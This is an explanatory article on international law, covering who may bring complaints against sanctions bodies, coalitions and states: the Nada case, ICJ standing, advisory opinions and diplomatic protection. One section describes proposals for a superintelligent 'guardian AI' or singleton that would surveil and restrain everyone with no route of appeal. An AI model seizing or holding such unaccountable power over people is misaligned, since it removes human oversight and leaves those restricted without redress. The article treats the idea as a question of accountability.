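# Who may bring a complaint against an international enforcer: states, firms and individuals

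## What an international enforcer is and what a complaint against it needs

An international enforcer is a body that imposes binding restrictions or uses coercion across borders. The United Nations Security Council acts as one when it orders every country to freeze a person's bank accounts, and so does a coalition of states when its soldiers hold prisoners in another country. Some writers on artificial intelligence have imagined a machine in this role. International law offers the people, companies and governments that an enforcer harms several ways to complain, each with its own rules about who may complain, against whom, and what the complaint can achieve.

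Youssef Nada, a businessman with Italian and Egyptian nationality, had lived since 1970 in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of about 1.6 square kilometres surrounded by Swiss territory. In November 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council added him to its list of people and organisations associated with Osama bin Laden and al-Qaeda. Switzerland, carrying out the Council's resolutions, banned him from entering or crossing its territory. After the local canton withdrew his border permit in October 2003, he could not lawfully leave the enclave without an exemption. In 2005 the Swiss federal prosecutor closed an investigation begun in 2001, finding the accusations against him unsubstantiated. The ban stayed because Swiss officials believed they could not delete a name while it was on the UN list. In November 2007 the Swiss Federal Court, the country's highest, accepted that he was in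 practice under house arrest but dismissed his appeal, admitting that "no effective remedy is available to the appellant". The European Court of Human Rights' *Nada v. Switzerland* (2012) gives the whole history.

The committee dropped Nada's name from the list in September 2009, by his account without explanation. No court ever had the power to remove it. Three years later he won a case, but against Switzerland, for the way it had applied the ban, as Northeastern University School of Law's *In Nada v. Switzerland, ECHR Finds Swiss Implementation of UN Counter-Terror Sanctions* (2012) reported.

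### Who does the enforcing

The committee put Nada on the sanctions list, and Switzerland closed its border to him. The law treats these as separate acts by separate parties.

An organisation sometimes acts through its own committees, officials or forces, as the Security Council did when its committee drew up the list. More often an organisation decides and states carry out the decision with their own police, banks and border guards. UN members promise in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, and the Swiss Federal Court found that the al-Qaeda resolutions were so detailed about the sanctions that national authorities had no choice over whom to sanction. States can also act together outside any organisation. The coalition that invaded Iraq in 2003 was an arrangement among governments, with no legal existence apart from its members.

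An organisation differs from a mere arrangement in having international legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties under international law in its own name. States have this capacity. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, advised in 1949 that the UN has it too and can bring claims of its own. A body that can hold duties can also breach them, so a complaint against the UN makes legal sense, whether or not any court will hear it. A coalition that is only an arrangement has no duties of its own, so the claimant has to bring the complaint against a particular member.

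NATO, the North Atlantic military alliance, falls between the two because it has its own command structure but its members take every decision by consensus. NATO told the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafts statements of the law, that each member "retains full responsibility for its decision". Janaby and Bashir (2012), in *The Right of Individuals to Take Judicial Action Against International Persons*, conclude from this that the alliance and the states under its command were jointly and individually responsible for any wrongful acts in the 2011 air campaign in Libya. In principle, a victim could therefore blame many parties, but each of them could also blame the others.

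### Five questions before the merits

Before any judge considers whether the enforcer did wrong, a complaint has to get past five questions.

A complaint needs a forum with *jurisdiction*, the legal power to decide the matter. No court has general power over all states and organisations. States create international courts and panels, usually by treaty, and these bodies can decide only what their founding texts assign to them. For example, Janaby and Bashir explain that the UN's human rights committees may consider an individual's complaint only if the state concerned has accepted that procedure. Human rights lawyers also use "jurisdiction" to mean the reach of a state's authority or control over people. Someone outside that reach generally has no claim against the state under a human rights treaty, even if the state has signed it and a court is available to hear complaints.

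*Standing* is a claimant's entitlement to have a particular complaint heard. Those who draft a forum's rules decide how widely to grant it, and a court can have jurisdiction over a dispute but still turn a claimant away for lack of standing. Ethiopia and Liberia sued South Africa over its rule of South West Africa, now Namibia. The International Court of Justice found in 1962 that it had jurisdiction, but ended the case in 1966 because the two countries had too little legal interest in the matter. Brown Weiss (2002), in *Invoking State Responsibility in the Twenty-first Century*, contrasts that case with far more generous rules. Under the 1993 environmental agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico, any person or non-governmental organisation residing in one of the three countries could assert that a government was failing to enforce its environmental law, without having to show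 any injury.

The forum must have power over the *respondent*, the party complained of. A treaty court normally has power only over the parties to its treaty. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights, and neither the UN nor the United States is a party to that convention. In national courts, international organisations and foreign states usually have immunity, which protects them from being sued.

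A complaint must concern an act that was legally the respondent's. *Attribution* is the rule that decides whose act it was, and it causes most trouble with soldiers, who wear a national uniform while serving under international command. Under the International Law Commission's 2011 articles on the responsibility of organisations, when a state lends troops to an organisation, their conduct is the organisation's if the organisation has "effective control" over it.

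The last question is whether the claimant first used the remedies available at home. This rule, called the *exhaustion of local remedies*, gives a state the chance to correct its own mistakes before international judges step in. Nada had challenged his listing all the way to the Federal Court, but he had not appealed when the migration office refused him permission to travel. The Federal Court therefore did not decide whether the office had handled those requests properly. The Swiss government later objected in Strasbourg that he had not used all his remedies. The objection did not defeat his case, though it can defeat a case outright.

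A complaint can fail on a single requirement even if it meets others. After the war in Kosovo, an international force known as KFOR, which included French troops, kept order under a Security Council resolution of 1999. Undetonated cluster bombs killed one child there and injured another. According to the European Court of Human Rights' overview of 2007, the complaint was that French soldiers had neither marked nor defused the bombs in the area they controlled. France is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, and individuals may petition the court against it. But in *Behrami and Behrami v. France and Saramati v. France, Germany and Norway* (2007), the judges declared the family's application inadmissible, along with another man's complaint about KFOR. They held that the conduct was "directly attributable to the UN", over which the court had no power. The court therefore never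 decided whether the soldiers had been careless.

A complaint against a coalition is also difficult when the court has no jurisdiction over the member that played the central part. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's deposed president, complained to the European Court of Human Rights against 21 European states that had joined the American-led coalition. RFE/RL's *European Rights Court Dismisses Hussein Lawsuit* (2006) lists his grounds, among them the right to life and the right to a fair trial. He argued that the 21 states together still held de facto power in Iraq after the handover to an Iraqi government in June 2004. In *Hussein v. Albania and Others* (2006), the court found the application inadmissible. He had not shown that he fell within those states' jurisdiction or that any of them had played a role in his arrest and detention, according to Oneindia's *European court dismisses Saddam's case against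 states* (2006). The United States had held him, but he could not bring a complaint against it in that court.

The outcome can change when it is known whose troops acted. In *Al-Jedda v. United Kingdom* (2011), another complaint about detention in Iraq, British troops had interned the man. The Strasbourg court held that the Security Council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority over the force's troops, and it attributed the internment to the United Kingdom. Janaby and Bashir rely on this ruling to argue that victims in Libya could seek redress from the individual states. The ruling helps those who can say whose soldiers did what, but that may be the hardest thing to find out for people bombed by a force of eighteen nations.

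### Why states came first

Several of these obstacles arose because international law began as a body of rules between sovereigns. A treaty was an agreement between governments, so when one government broke it, the other was entitled to complain. A merchant or traveller mistreated by a foreign state was not a party to the treaty, and usually needed their own government to treat the injury as an injury to itself and take up the claim. In practice, too, no judge could compel a sovereign to appear, so courts between states depended on consent, and governments had little reason to consent to being sued by private people.

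States did make exceptions, and Janaby and Bashir list the early ones. A 1907 treaty let individuals bring cases before the Central American Court of Justice, founded by five states. A Hague convention of the same year would have let individuals appeal to an International Prize Court, but it never entered into force. The Treaty of Versailles in 1919 opened arbitral tribunals to private claims against Germany, and a tribunal under the 1922 Upper Silesia convention accepted claims by people against their own state. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Security Council set up a compensation commission that received more than 2.6 million claims, mostly from individuals, totalling about 352 billion dollars.

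States, acting by treaty or through the Council, created each of these routes and decided who could face claims. In 1919 and 1991 they chose the loser of a war. Private people could not bring a claim against the victorious coalition or the Council itself in any of these examples.

A person can hold a right without being able to enforce it. A state may breach a duty it owes directly to a person, while every available court accepts complaints only from governments or has no power over the wrongdoer. Since 1907 the rules of war have included a duty to pay compensation for violations, and Janaby and Bashir read it as a duty towards individuals. They also rely on a clause, found in both the International Law Commission's articles on states and its articles on organisations, which says the rules there are "without prejudice to any right" that a person or other non-state entity may have directly.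 From this they conclude that injured Libyans have the right to claim against NATO and its members. That conclusion goes further than the clause, which preserves existing rights but doesn't create new ones or name a forum to hear them. James Crawford, who saw the articles on states through to completion, was more careful in a remark that Brown Weiss quotes. He said that obligations "may exist" to persons and entities that are clearly not only states, and that these "may invoke responsibility", which leaves open where they may do so.

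Nada's case has the same gap. The Federal Court agreed that the Security Council must act within the purposes of the Charter, which include respect for human rights, but held that member states may not refuse to carry out a Council decision on the ground that it conflicts with the Charter. The only exception was for peremptory norms, the few rules from which no state may depart, such as the ban on torture. The court did not count the right to a fair trial among them.

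### The guardian AI

A guardian AI is a hypothetical superintelligent system with the limited task of preventing catastrophe and the power to enforce that limit on everyone. Older proposals gave the machine a broader task. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described a "Sysop", an AI that would serve as the operating system for all matter in the Solar System and grant any request that respects its "citizenship rules". Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a mildly superhuman system with worldwide surveillance and a robot workforce that would hold back dangerous technology for up to 200 years. A paper version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, followed in 2012. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used the general term "singleton" for a world with a single highest decision-maker, which could be a machine acting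 as a "subtle enforcer" of background conditions. His later book *Superintelligence* uses "sovereign" for an AI with an open-ended mandate to act in the world.

Such a system could stop a state from building a weapon or a firm from developing a rival AI, and it might watch everyone to do so. These texts contain very little about complaints. Someone who tried to aim a laser at a neighbour's house would get an "illegal operation" error from the Sysop, and Yudkowsky describes no way to appeal it. Goertzel's nanny must stay open to suggestions from "intelligent, thoughtful humans" that it has misread its goals. It must also avoid acts that a strong majority would oppose, but this offers little protection to one person whom the majority is willing to see restricted. For sovereigns, the reading notes *From Superintelligence* mention a preview that the system's sponsors would ratify. Rost (2026)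 sets a higher standard in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, which holds that an institution of this kind is accountable only if someone can require it to justify its decisions to an appropriate forum and impose consequences when it performs badly.

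## The International Court of Justice, open to states only

Youssef Nada could not have taken the Security Council's sanctions committee to the International Court of Justice. Under Article 34(1) of the Court's Statute, the treaty that governs it, "only States may be parties in cases before the Court." The rule excluded both Nada, as an individual, and the committee, as part of an organisation. It also excludes companies. Private individuals still send applications almost every day, as Suedi notes in *Standing* (2025), and the registry answers each with a standard letter that cites the article.

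The Court can hear a state's complaint only if the respondent state has consented. Every UN member is automatically a party to the Court's Statute, but that alone does not count as consent. A state can consent by agreeing with another state to bring a particular dispute to the Court, or by joining a treaty with a clause that sends disputes about the treaty there. It may also declare in advance that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction towards any other state that has done the same, though many such declarations contain exceptions.

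Article 34(1) of the Court's Statute bars organisations such as the UN and NATO from being parties to a case, even if they consent. An organisation and a state can instead agree to arbitration, one of the methods that the International Law Commission's 2026 guidelines on disputes with organisations cover. A government that wants a judgment from the Court has to sue a state whose consent covers the complaint.

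### Suing the members instead

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed a Pan Am airliner over the Scottish town of Lockerbie, killing 270 people. The United States and the United Kingdom demanded that Libya hand over two suspects. Libya replied that the 1971 Montreal Convention, a treaty on crimes against aircraft, allowed it to prosecute the men itself, and on 3 March 1992 it sued both countries at the International Court of Justice under the treaty's disputes clause. On 31 March, three days after the judges had heard Libya's request for interim protection, the Security Council ordered Libya to comply with the demands and imposed an air and arms embargo.

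The Court refused the request two weeks later, by eleven votes to five. Under Article 103 of the Charter, a UN member's duty to carry out the Council's decisions prevails over its duties under any other treaty, and the Court took the provisional view that this included the Montreal Convention. In 1998 the judges nevertheless allowed the cases to go ahead, because Libya had filed them before the Council adopted its binding resolutions. They were to decide at the full hearing whether those resolutions had made Libya's claims pointless, but that hearing never took place. Libya surrendered the suspects in 1999, and a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands convicted one of them in 2001. The three governments ended the litigation in September 2003, after eleven years, without a ruling on whether the Council had acted lawfully.

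Yugoslavia got less far when it sued ten of NATO's nineteen members on 29 April 1999, five weeks into the alliance's bombing campaign over Kosovo, for the unlawful use of force and for genocide. The Court struck out the cases against the United States and Spain that June because neither country had given consent that covered them. Both had refused to let the Court decide disputes under the Genocide Convention without their agreement. The United States had no general declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction in force. Spain had one, but it excluded suits by any state that had accepted the Court's jurisdiction less than a year before suing, and Yugoslavia had accepted it only days before.

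The Court dismissed the other eight cases, against Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal and the United Kingdom, in December 2004. Yugoslavia had not been a UN member when it filed, so it was not a party to the Statute and the Court had not been open to it. All the judges agreed that the cases had to end, but seven objected to this ground because they thought it was hard to reconcile with the Court's earlier decisions. No judge ever ruled on whether the bombing was lawful.

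Even if a claimant finds a member that has consented, the member may argue that the Court would have to judge someone absent from the case. This defence comes from the *Monetary Gold* case of 1954. German forces had taken gold belonging to Albania's national bank from Rome in 1943, and after the war Italy and the United Kingdom both claimed it. Italy's claim rested on an alleged wrong by Albania, which had nationalised the bank. Albania had not consented to the case, and the Court declined to decide it because Albania's responsibility would have been its "very subject-matter". In 1995 the Court dismissed Portugal's complaint against Australia over a treaty on the seabed off East Timor for the same reason, because it would first have had to judge the conduct of Indonesia, which was occupying the territory and had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

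North Macedonia's case against Greece shows a limit to the rule. Greece had promised in 1995 not to object if North Macedonia applied to join international organisations under a provisional name. At its 2008 summit, NATO declined to invite North Macedonia to join after Greece objected. Greece argued that the decision was NATO's and that the Court could not review it in NATO's absence. In 2011 the Court answered that it needed to judge only Greece's conduct, and found by fifteen votes to one that Greece had broken its promise. The Court declared the breach but granted North Macedonia no other remedy.

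This approach can work for a claimant state when a member state has itself broken a duty, whether by its vote or through its soldiers. It helps much less when the complaint is that the organisation's decision was unlawful.

### Appeals from the civil aviation Council

In civil aviation, the Court can review an organisation's decision without making the organisation a party. The 1944 Chicago Convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport. Under the convention, ICAO's governing Council decides disputes about the treaty that governments cannot settle by negotiation. A state that loses there may appeal to the Court. The other state is its opponent in the appeal, but the judges examine whether the Council decided correctly.

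Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates used this route against Qatar, after cutting relations with it in June 2017 and closing their airspace to its aircraft. When Qatar complained to the ICAO Council, the four states objected that the real dispute was about Qatar's alleged support for terrorism, which an aviation body had no power to judge. The Council rejected the objection and they appealed, but the Court ruled for Qatar in July 2020. It held that a disagreement about overflight was still a disagreement about the Chicago Convention, even if it had grown out of a wider conflict and the four states planned to justify the closures by citing Qatar's own breaches.

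Russia has brought the latest appeal. The Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025) reports that on 12 May 2025 the Council found Russia responsible for the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over Ukraine in July 2014, in which 298 people died. The Netherlands and Australia had brought the complaint in 2022, relying on the convention's ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) dates the Council's decision to 30 June 2025 and Russia's appeal to 18 September. The Associated Press' *Russia appeals global aviation agency's decision blaming it for downing MH17* (2025) quotes the Russian foreign ministry as contesting the decision "on all grounds", including jurisdiction and the findings of fact.

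The appeal appears to still be pending. The Qatar appeals took two years from filing to judgment, and under the Chicago Convention an appeal suspends a decision of this kind until the Court rules. The victims' relatives are not parties at any stage and depend on the two governments to continue the case. The procedure covers only aviation, and a state under Security Council sanctions has no equivalent right of appeal.

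### When a state that was not harmed may sue

A government that persecutes its own people may injure no other state, and for a long time this meant that nobody could sue it in The Hague. The leading authority was the Court's 1966 decision against Ethiopia and Liberia, over South African rule in what is now Namibia. Chow's *On Obligations Erga Omnes Partes* (2021) explains that the judges split evenly and the president's casting vote decided the case. The prevailing judges divided the terms under which South Africa governed the territory into clauses that protected the inhabitants and clauses that gave other states benefits, such as trading rights, and held that an individual state could sue only over its own benefits. In 1970 the Court remarked in *Barcelona Traction* that all states have a legal interest in protecting certain basic rights, which left it uncertain how much of the 1966 decision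 survived.

The Court now accepts that some treaties create *obligations erga omnes partes*, which each party owes to all the others, so any party may complain of a breach. It first allowed a claim on this basis in *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012). Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad whom victims accused of torture, was living in Senegal. The Convention against Torture required Senegal to prosecute or extradite him, and it had done neither. The Court held that Belgium could sue because it was a party to the convention, and did not rely on the Belgian nationality of some of Habré's accusers. The judges ordered Senegal to put the case to its prosecutors without further delay if it did not extradite him, and in 2016 a special court in Dakar convicted him.

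The Gambia then used the principle for a people with whom it had no direct connection. In November 2019 it sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention for the army's attacks on the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. It acted on behalf of the 57 members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, according to IIMM's *ICJ*, a case history from the UN's investigative mechanism for Myanmar. Myanmar argued that the organisation was the real applicant and that Article 34(1) barred organisations from suing. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2022) because The Gambia had sued in its own name, which a state can do even with an organisation's political or financial backing.

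Critics object that states never agreed to this doctrine when they signed the treaties. Chow notes that a dissenting judge in the Belgian case called it "a rabbit from a magician's hat", and that other writers fear it will encourage politically motivated suits. The need for consent to the Court's jurisdiction limits that danger. In the East Timor case the Court said that the universal character of a duty and consent to jurisdiction are "two different things". A state that has rejected a treaty's disputes clause cannot be sued under that clause, however grave the breach. The genocide claim against the United States over Kosovo would have met the same obstacle whichever country had brought it.

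On 19 November 2026 the Court found, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide. ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026) reports that the Court had never before found a state responsible for committing genocide. The judges ordered Myanmar to investigate and punish those responsible, to let displaced Rohingya return safely, and to pay compensation. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026), the Court also ordered, for the first time, reparation for victims at the request of a state that was not itself injured. The International Law Commission's articles provide for such a request, but the Commission had acknowledged that the provision went somewhat beyond settled law, and governments had hardly ever relied on it. The Court rejected The Gambia's most ambitious demand, citizenship for all Rohingya, as "beyond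 the scope" of what was appropriate.

Myanmar has two years to report on the return of the displaced and on the amount and form of compensation, and the Court will settle those questions in a later phase. If Myanmar ignores the orders, the Court can only report it to the Security Council.

The Rohingya have no independent place in the proceedings. The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) lists people from several Rohingya organisations as representatives, but as members of The Gambia's delegation. The Gambia decided what to ask for, and could settle on terms the Rohingya disliked. Bajpai (2026), in *Standing Is Not Representation*, asks who will speak for them in the compensation phase, when their interests are most likely to diverge from The Gambia's. The Gambia, which has lost nothing itself, speaks both for a survivor who may want money now and for another who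 may want land back or a passport.

### Advisory opinions

The Court can also give an advisory opinion on a legal question without deciding a case. There is no claimant or respondent, so a state cannot block the opinion by withholding consent. The UN General Assembly and the Security Council may ask about any legal question. Other UN organs and specialised agencies need the Assembly's authorisation and may ask only about matters within their own work. In 1996 the Court declined to answer the World Health Organization's question about the legality of using nuclear weapons because it fell outside the agency's activities. States, firms and individuals cannot request an opinion themselves.

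A government with a grievance against the Security Council could try to persuade a majority of the General Assembly to ask the Court for an advisory opinion. It is uncertain how closely the judges would examine the Council's decision. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the Court said it had no powers of judicial review over UN organs, but it still considered the objections to the relevant resolutions.

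An advisory opinion is not binding by itself, though governments and courts give it considerable weight. States can agree in a treaty to treat one as decisive. The 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities does this for disputes between the UN and a member state. This is about as close as a government can come to suing the UN at the Court, and a UN body must still request the opinion.

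The Court decides who may take part, inviting states and international organisations that it thinks can supply useful information. It can also invite other bodies, as it did before giving its opinion of 21 May 2026 on the right to strike. The request came from the International Labour Organization (ILO), whose Governing Body has 28 members for governments, 14 for employers and 14 for workers. The members had disagreed for years about whether a 1948 convention on freedom of association protects the right to strike, even though it does not mention strikes. According to the International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), the Governing Body asked the judges to let employers' and workers' organisations participate, and the Court invited six bodies because of the ILO's unusual structure. Two represented employers, three represented trade unions and one represented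 cooperatives.

Five of the six filed written statements and four spoke at the hearings in October 2025. The International Trade Union Confederation and the International Organisation of Employers addressed the judges after the ILO's lawyer and before any government. One participant argued that the Court should refuse to answer because an opinion would decide a dispute between employers and workers without their consent. The judges disagreed because the ILO's constitution provides for the Court to hear questions about its conventions. UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* reports that they held by ten votes to four that the convention protects the right to strike. They did not decide how far the right extends or on what conditions.

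Private bodies argued in the Court on nearly the same terms as governments. They could do so because the ILO had given them general consultative status and asked the Court to hear them. Other campaign groups may submit a statement, but under the Court's practice directions it does not become part of the case file.

For a time the advisory procedure also served as an unequal form of appeal in staff disputes. Ana Teresa Saez García worked for an anti-desertification body hosted by the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming projects. The fund did not renew her contract, and in 2010 the ILO's administrative tribunal, which hears complaints by the staff of many organisations, ruled in her favour. Under the tribunal's statute, the fund could challenge the ruling by asking the Court for an opinion, which would be binding in this procedure, but she could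 not have done the same if she had lost.

The judges were uneasy about this inequality. They held no oral hearing, because the fund could have spoken at one and she could not, and they required the fund to pass on her written arguments. In February 2012 they unanimously upheld the tribunal's decision, but questioned whether a procedure designed in 1946 met modern standards of equal access to courts. In 2016 the ILO deleted the provision that let the organisation appeal, so neither side can now appeal to the court.

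### Whether to let individuals in

The ten jurists who drafted the rule in Article 34(1) in 1920, for the Court's predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice, considered admitting private claimants but decided against it. Suedi reports that two of them were in favour. One, the French professor Albert de Lapradelle, was thinking of people who had contracted with a state whose courts then refused to hear them. Lord Phillimore, a British judge, replied that such people knew the risk when they signed, and that no state would ever let a private person sue it before an international court. His prediction has proved wrong outside the Court, since individuals now sue states before human rights courts and investors sue them before arbitrators.

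Supporters of a change argue that much of international law now deals directly with people and companies, so a court that cannot hear them is out of date. In 1954 Hersch Lauterpacht, later a judge of the Court, made a more modest argument, asking why it should not hear a dispute between a state and a private party if the state agreed to that particular case.

Suedi accepts that individuals' place in modern law would justify letting them bring cases, but thinks the change is impractical. Few states would consent. Even at the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, which exists to protect individuals, only eight of thirty member states by Suedi's count have accepted complaints from them. The number of applications could also overwhelm the fifteen judges, as the European human rights court's caseload suggests. Screening applications might help, but it could leave very few. Between 1929 and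 1939, minority groups sent 950 petitions to the League of Nations, the UN's forerunner, and only 16 reached the agenda of its Council, the only body that could refer them to the Permanent Court.

The argument about consent is weaker against Lauterpacht's version, under which an unwilling state could stay out. The strongest obstacle is that the amendment needs a two-thirds vote of the General Assembly and ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Those five would have to approve a new way of suing states, including themselves. Lauterpacht's proposal also kept a state on one side of every case, so it would not have allowed Nada to sue the UN. Suedi would prefer the Court to use its control over its own procedure to bring the people affected into cases between states.

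### Entities that are not recognised as states

Article 34(1) admits "States" without defining them, so it can be unclear whether a government that runs a territory without general recognition has access to the Court. UN membership settles the question for 193 countries. A territory outside the UN can gain access by joining the Statute separately or by depositing a declaration under a Security Council resolution of 1946, but somebody still has to decide whether it is a state.

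Palestine has tested the rule that only states may sue. The General Assembly has treated Palestine as a non-member observer state since 2012, and in September 2018 Palestine sued the United States for moving its embassy to Jerusalem. The United States answered that it did not recognise Palestine and had no treaty relations with it. Palestine asked in 2021 to postpone the hearing, and the Court has not ruled on whether Palestine may sue.

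The Court has been more flexible in advisory proceedings. In 2004 it heard Palestine on the wall that Israel was building in the West Bank. When the General Assembly, at Serbia's initiative, asked about Kosovo's declaration of independence, the judges invited the declaration's authors to submit arguments, without deciding whether Kosovo was a state. In both cases a UN body had first asked the Court for an opinion. Taiwan, whose government lost its UN seat in 1971, would also need the General Assembly to request one, and it has no vote there.

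## Diplomatic protection, where a government takes up its national's claim

A person or company with no access to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) can ask their own government to take up the complaint, a process called diplomatic protection. The government acts in its own name against the state that caused the harm. It may protest, negotiate or propose arbitration, and it may sue if the other state has accepted a court's jurisdiction. In principle, Italy or Egypt could have brought a claim against Switzerland over the travel ban on their national Youssef Nada, but international law did not oblige them to.

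The Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel gave the reasoning in 1758, writing that "whoever ill-treats a citizen indirectly injures the State". The Permanent Court of International Justice adopted it in 1924 in a case between Greece and Britain. The Ottoman authorities had granted a Greek national named Mavrommatis concessions for public works in Palestine, and Greece complained that Britain, which governed Palestine after the First World War, would not honour them. Britain objected that the quarrel was with a private businessman and that the Court could hear only disputes between states. The judges let the case proceed as Greece's claim, because a government taking up its national's case "is in reality asserting its own right" to have other states treat its people lawfully. In 1925 the Court upheld the Jerusalem concessions but awarded no money because Greece had not proved any loss.

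The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Diplomatic Protection with commentaries* (2006) call it a fiction and an exaggeration to say that an injury to a national is an injury to the state. A claim can end because the injured person later changed nationality, which should not matter if the state were really the victim. The Commission thinks the fiction served a purpose when individuals had no rights of their own in international law. Its articles leave open whether a government now asserts its own right, its national's right or both.

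### The conditions for a claim

The 2006 articles have not become a treaty. They mostly restate customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding, and the commentaries usually indicate where the articles go further.

The respondent state must have broken international law. Harm alone is not enough, so a government cannot bring this kind of claim for a trader ruined by lawful sanctions. The articles do not list which acts count as wrongful. For a long time, claims mainly concerned breaches of a minimum standard of treatment for foreigners, but in 2007 the ICJ confirmed that a government may also claim for violations of its national's human rights.

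The victim must also be a national of the state bringing the claim. Each state decides who its nationals are, within the limits of international law. In 1955 the ICJ appeared to also require a genuine connection between the person and the state. Liechtenstein had claimed against Guatemala for Friedrich Nottebohm, a German-born businessman who had taken Liechtenstein's nationality in 1939. The Court rejected the claim because his ties to Liechtenstein were very weak and he had lived in Guatemala for over 34 years. The International Law Commission reads the decision narrowly and warns that a general test of genuine connection would leave millions of migrants without protection.

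The victim must be a national of the claiming state continuously from the date of injury until the government officially presents the claim. Otherwise people could change nationality after an injury to get a more powerful government to take up their claim. The International Law Commission allows an exception for someone who loses one nationality and acquires another for a reason unrelated to the claim, such as marriage. Even then, the new government cannot claim against the old one for an injury that predates the change. A claim also lapses if the victim becomes a national of the respondent state while the claim is pending.

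Before the government can bring the claim, the victim must exhaust local remedies. This means taking the essence of the complaint through the respondent's courts, up to the highest one that might hear it, even if that court can choose its cases. Administrative appeals count as remedies if they can lead to a binding decision, but pleas for mercy and complaints to an ombudsman generally don't count.

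The victim need not continue pursuing local remedies if the local courts offer "no reasonable possibility" of effective redress. The Commission chose this wording as a compromise between an older test that required remedies to be obviously futile, which it thought too harsh, and another that excused anyone without a reasonable prospect of success, which it thought too lenient. A poor chance of winning is therefore no excuse, but the victim need not use a court that has no power over the dispute or is notorious for its lack of independence. The requirement also ends if the respondent causes undue delay, and it may end if the victim is banned from entering the country.

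The articles also excuse victims from exhausting local remedies if they had no relevant connection with the respondent state when the injury happened. This exception matters for harm that crosses borders. A merchant who settles abroad accepts the local courts along with the local law, but someone in Scandinavia exposed to fallout from Chernobyl had made no such choice. The Commission admits that court decisions and state practice give no clear guidance here, so a government relying on the exception should expect the respondent state to contest it.

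The requirement to exhaust local remedies does not apply if the main injury is to the state itself. The United States could therefore bring a claim against Iran over the diplomats taken hostage in 1979 without their first seeking a remedy in Iranian courts.

Even when a victim meets every condition, the government may refuse to take up the claim. In 1970 the ICJ described the state as "the sole judge to decide whether its protection will be granted". The government may also settle for less than the victim wants or drop the claim before it is resolved, for political reasons unrelated to the claim.

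On the traditional view, any compensation belongs to the government too. Edwin Parker, the umpire of a claims commission between the United States and Germany, said in 1925 that the nation had "complete control over the fund". He added that he knew of no government that had hesitated to pass on an award made for a named person, except in cases of fraud or mistake. When governments settle many claims for a lump sum, each victim may receive much less than they asked for. The 2006 articles recommend that a government consult the victim about the remedy and hand over the money, less reasonable deductions. The International Law Commission did not think that states yet regarded themselves as bound to do so.

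### Guinea's claim for Ahmadou Diallo

Ahmadou Sadio Diallo was a Guinean businessman who had lived for 32 years in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. He was trying to recover debts that he believed the state and several partly state-owned firms owed to two companies he ran there. In November 1995 the authorities arrested him without giving reasons. They held him for 72 days in all and expelled him on 31 January 1996. Guinea sued in December 1998.

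The Congo objected that Diallo had not exhausted his local remedies. However, its officials had recorded his expulsion as a "refusal of entry", which Congolese law did not allow him to appeal. In 2007 the ICJ held that the Congo could not benefit from having described the expulsion this way, and that asking the government to reconsider would have been a request for a favour rather than a legal remedy. The court therefore let Guinea's claim for the arrest and expulsion proceed, but excluded the claims for injuries to the two companies because they were Congolese.

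In November 2010 the Court found that the Congo had violated the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights by detaining and expelling him. The Congo had also failed to respect his right to contact Guinean consular officials. The two governments did not agree on compensation within the six months allowed, so the Court set the amount in June 2012.

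In *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo (Republic of Guinea v. Democratic Republic of the Congo)* (2012), the ICJ awarded 85,000 dollars for Diallo's psychological suffering and damage to his reputation, and 10,000 for belongings in his flat. Guinea had also claimed about 6.4 million dollars for earnings lost after his expulsion, on the basis that his companies had paid him 25,000 a month, but it produced no bank, tax or company records to support the figure. The judges also cited against him a July 1995 certificate declaring him "temporarily destitute", which he had obtained to avoid the cost of registering a judgment that one of his companies had won.

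Guinea originally asked for more than 31 billion dollars, according to International Law Observer's *The ICJ Issues the Diallo Compensation Judgment* (2012). It also requested 500,000 dollars for its legal costs, but the Court made it bear them itself. The final award was less than a fifth of that 500,000 dollars. It came thirteen and a half years after Guinea filed the case and more than sixteen years after the expulsion.

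The Court ordered the Congo to pay Guinea. It recalled that the money was meant to repair Diallo's injury, but did not order Guinea to pass it on to him. This was only the second time that the ICJ had fixed a sum of compensation, as Giorgetti (2012) noted in *Introductory Note to the International Court of Justice*. Diallo also obtained a finding that the Congo had wronged him, which had some value after his public disgrace. However, few governments would spend this much time and money on one citizen.

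### Companies and their shareholders

Guinea could not claim most of the money in Diallo's case because a company has a nationality separate from that of its owners. The leading decision on this rule concerned Barcelona Traction, a company incorporated in Toronto in 1911. By 1936, its subsidiaries supplied most of Catalonia's electricity. Belgium said that Belgians owned most of the company's shares.

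After the Spanish Civil War, Spain's exchange authorities refused the company the foreign currency it needed to pay interest on its sterling bonds. In February 1948 three Spaniards who had recently bought some of these bonds asked a court in Reus to declare the company bankrupt. The court did so three days later. Officials seized the assets and dismissed the managers, and in 1952 a newly formed Spanish company bought the business at auction.

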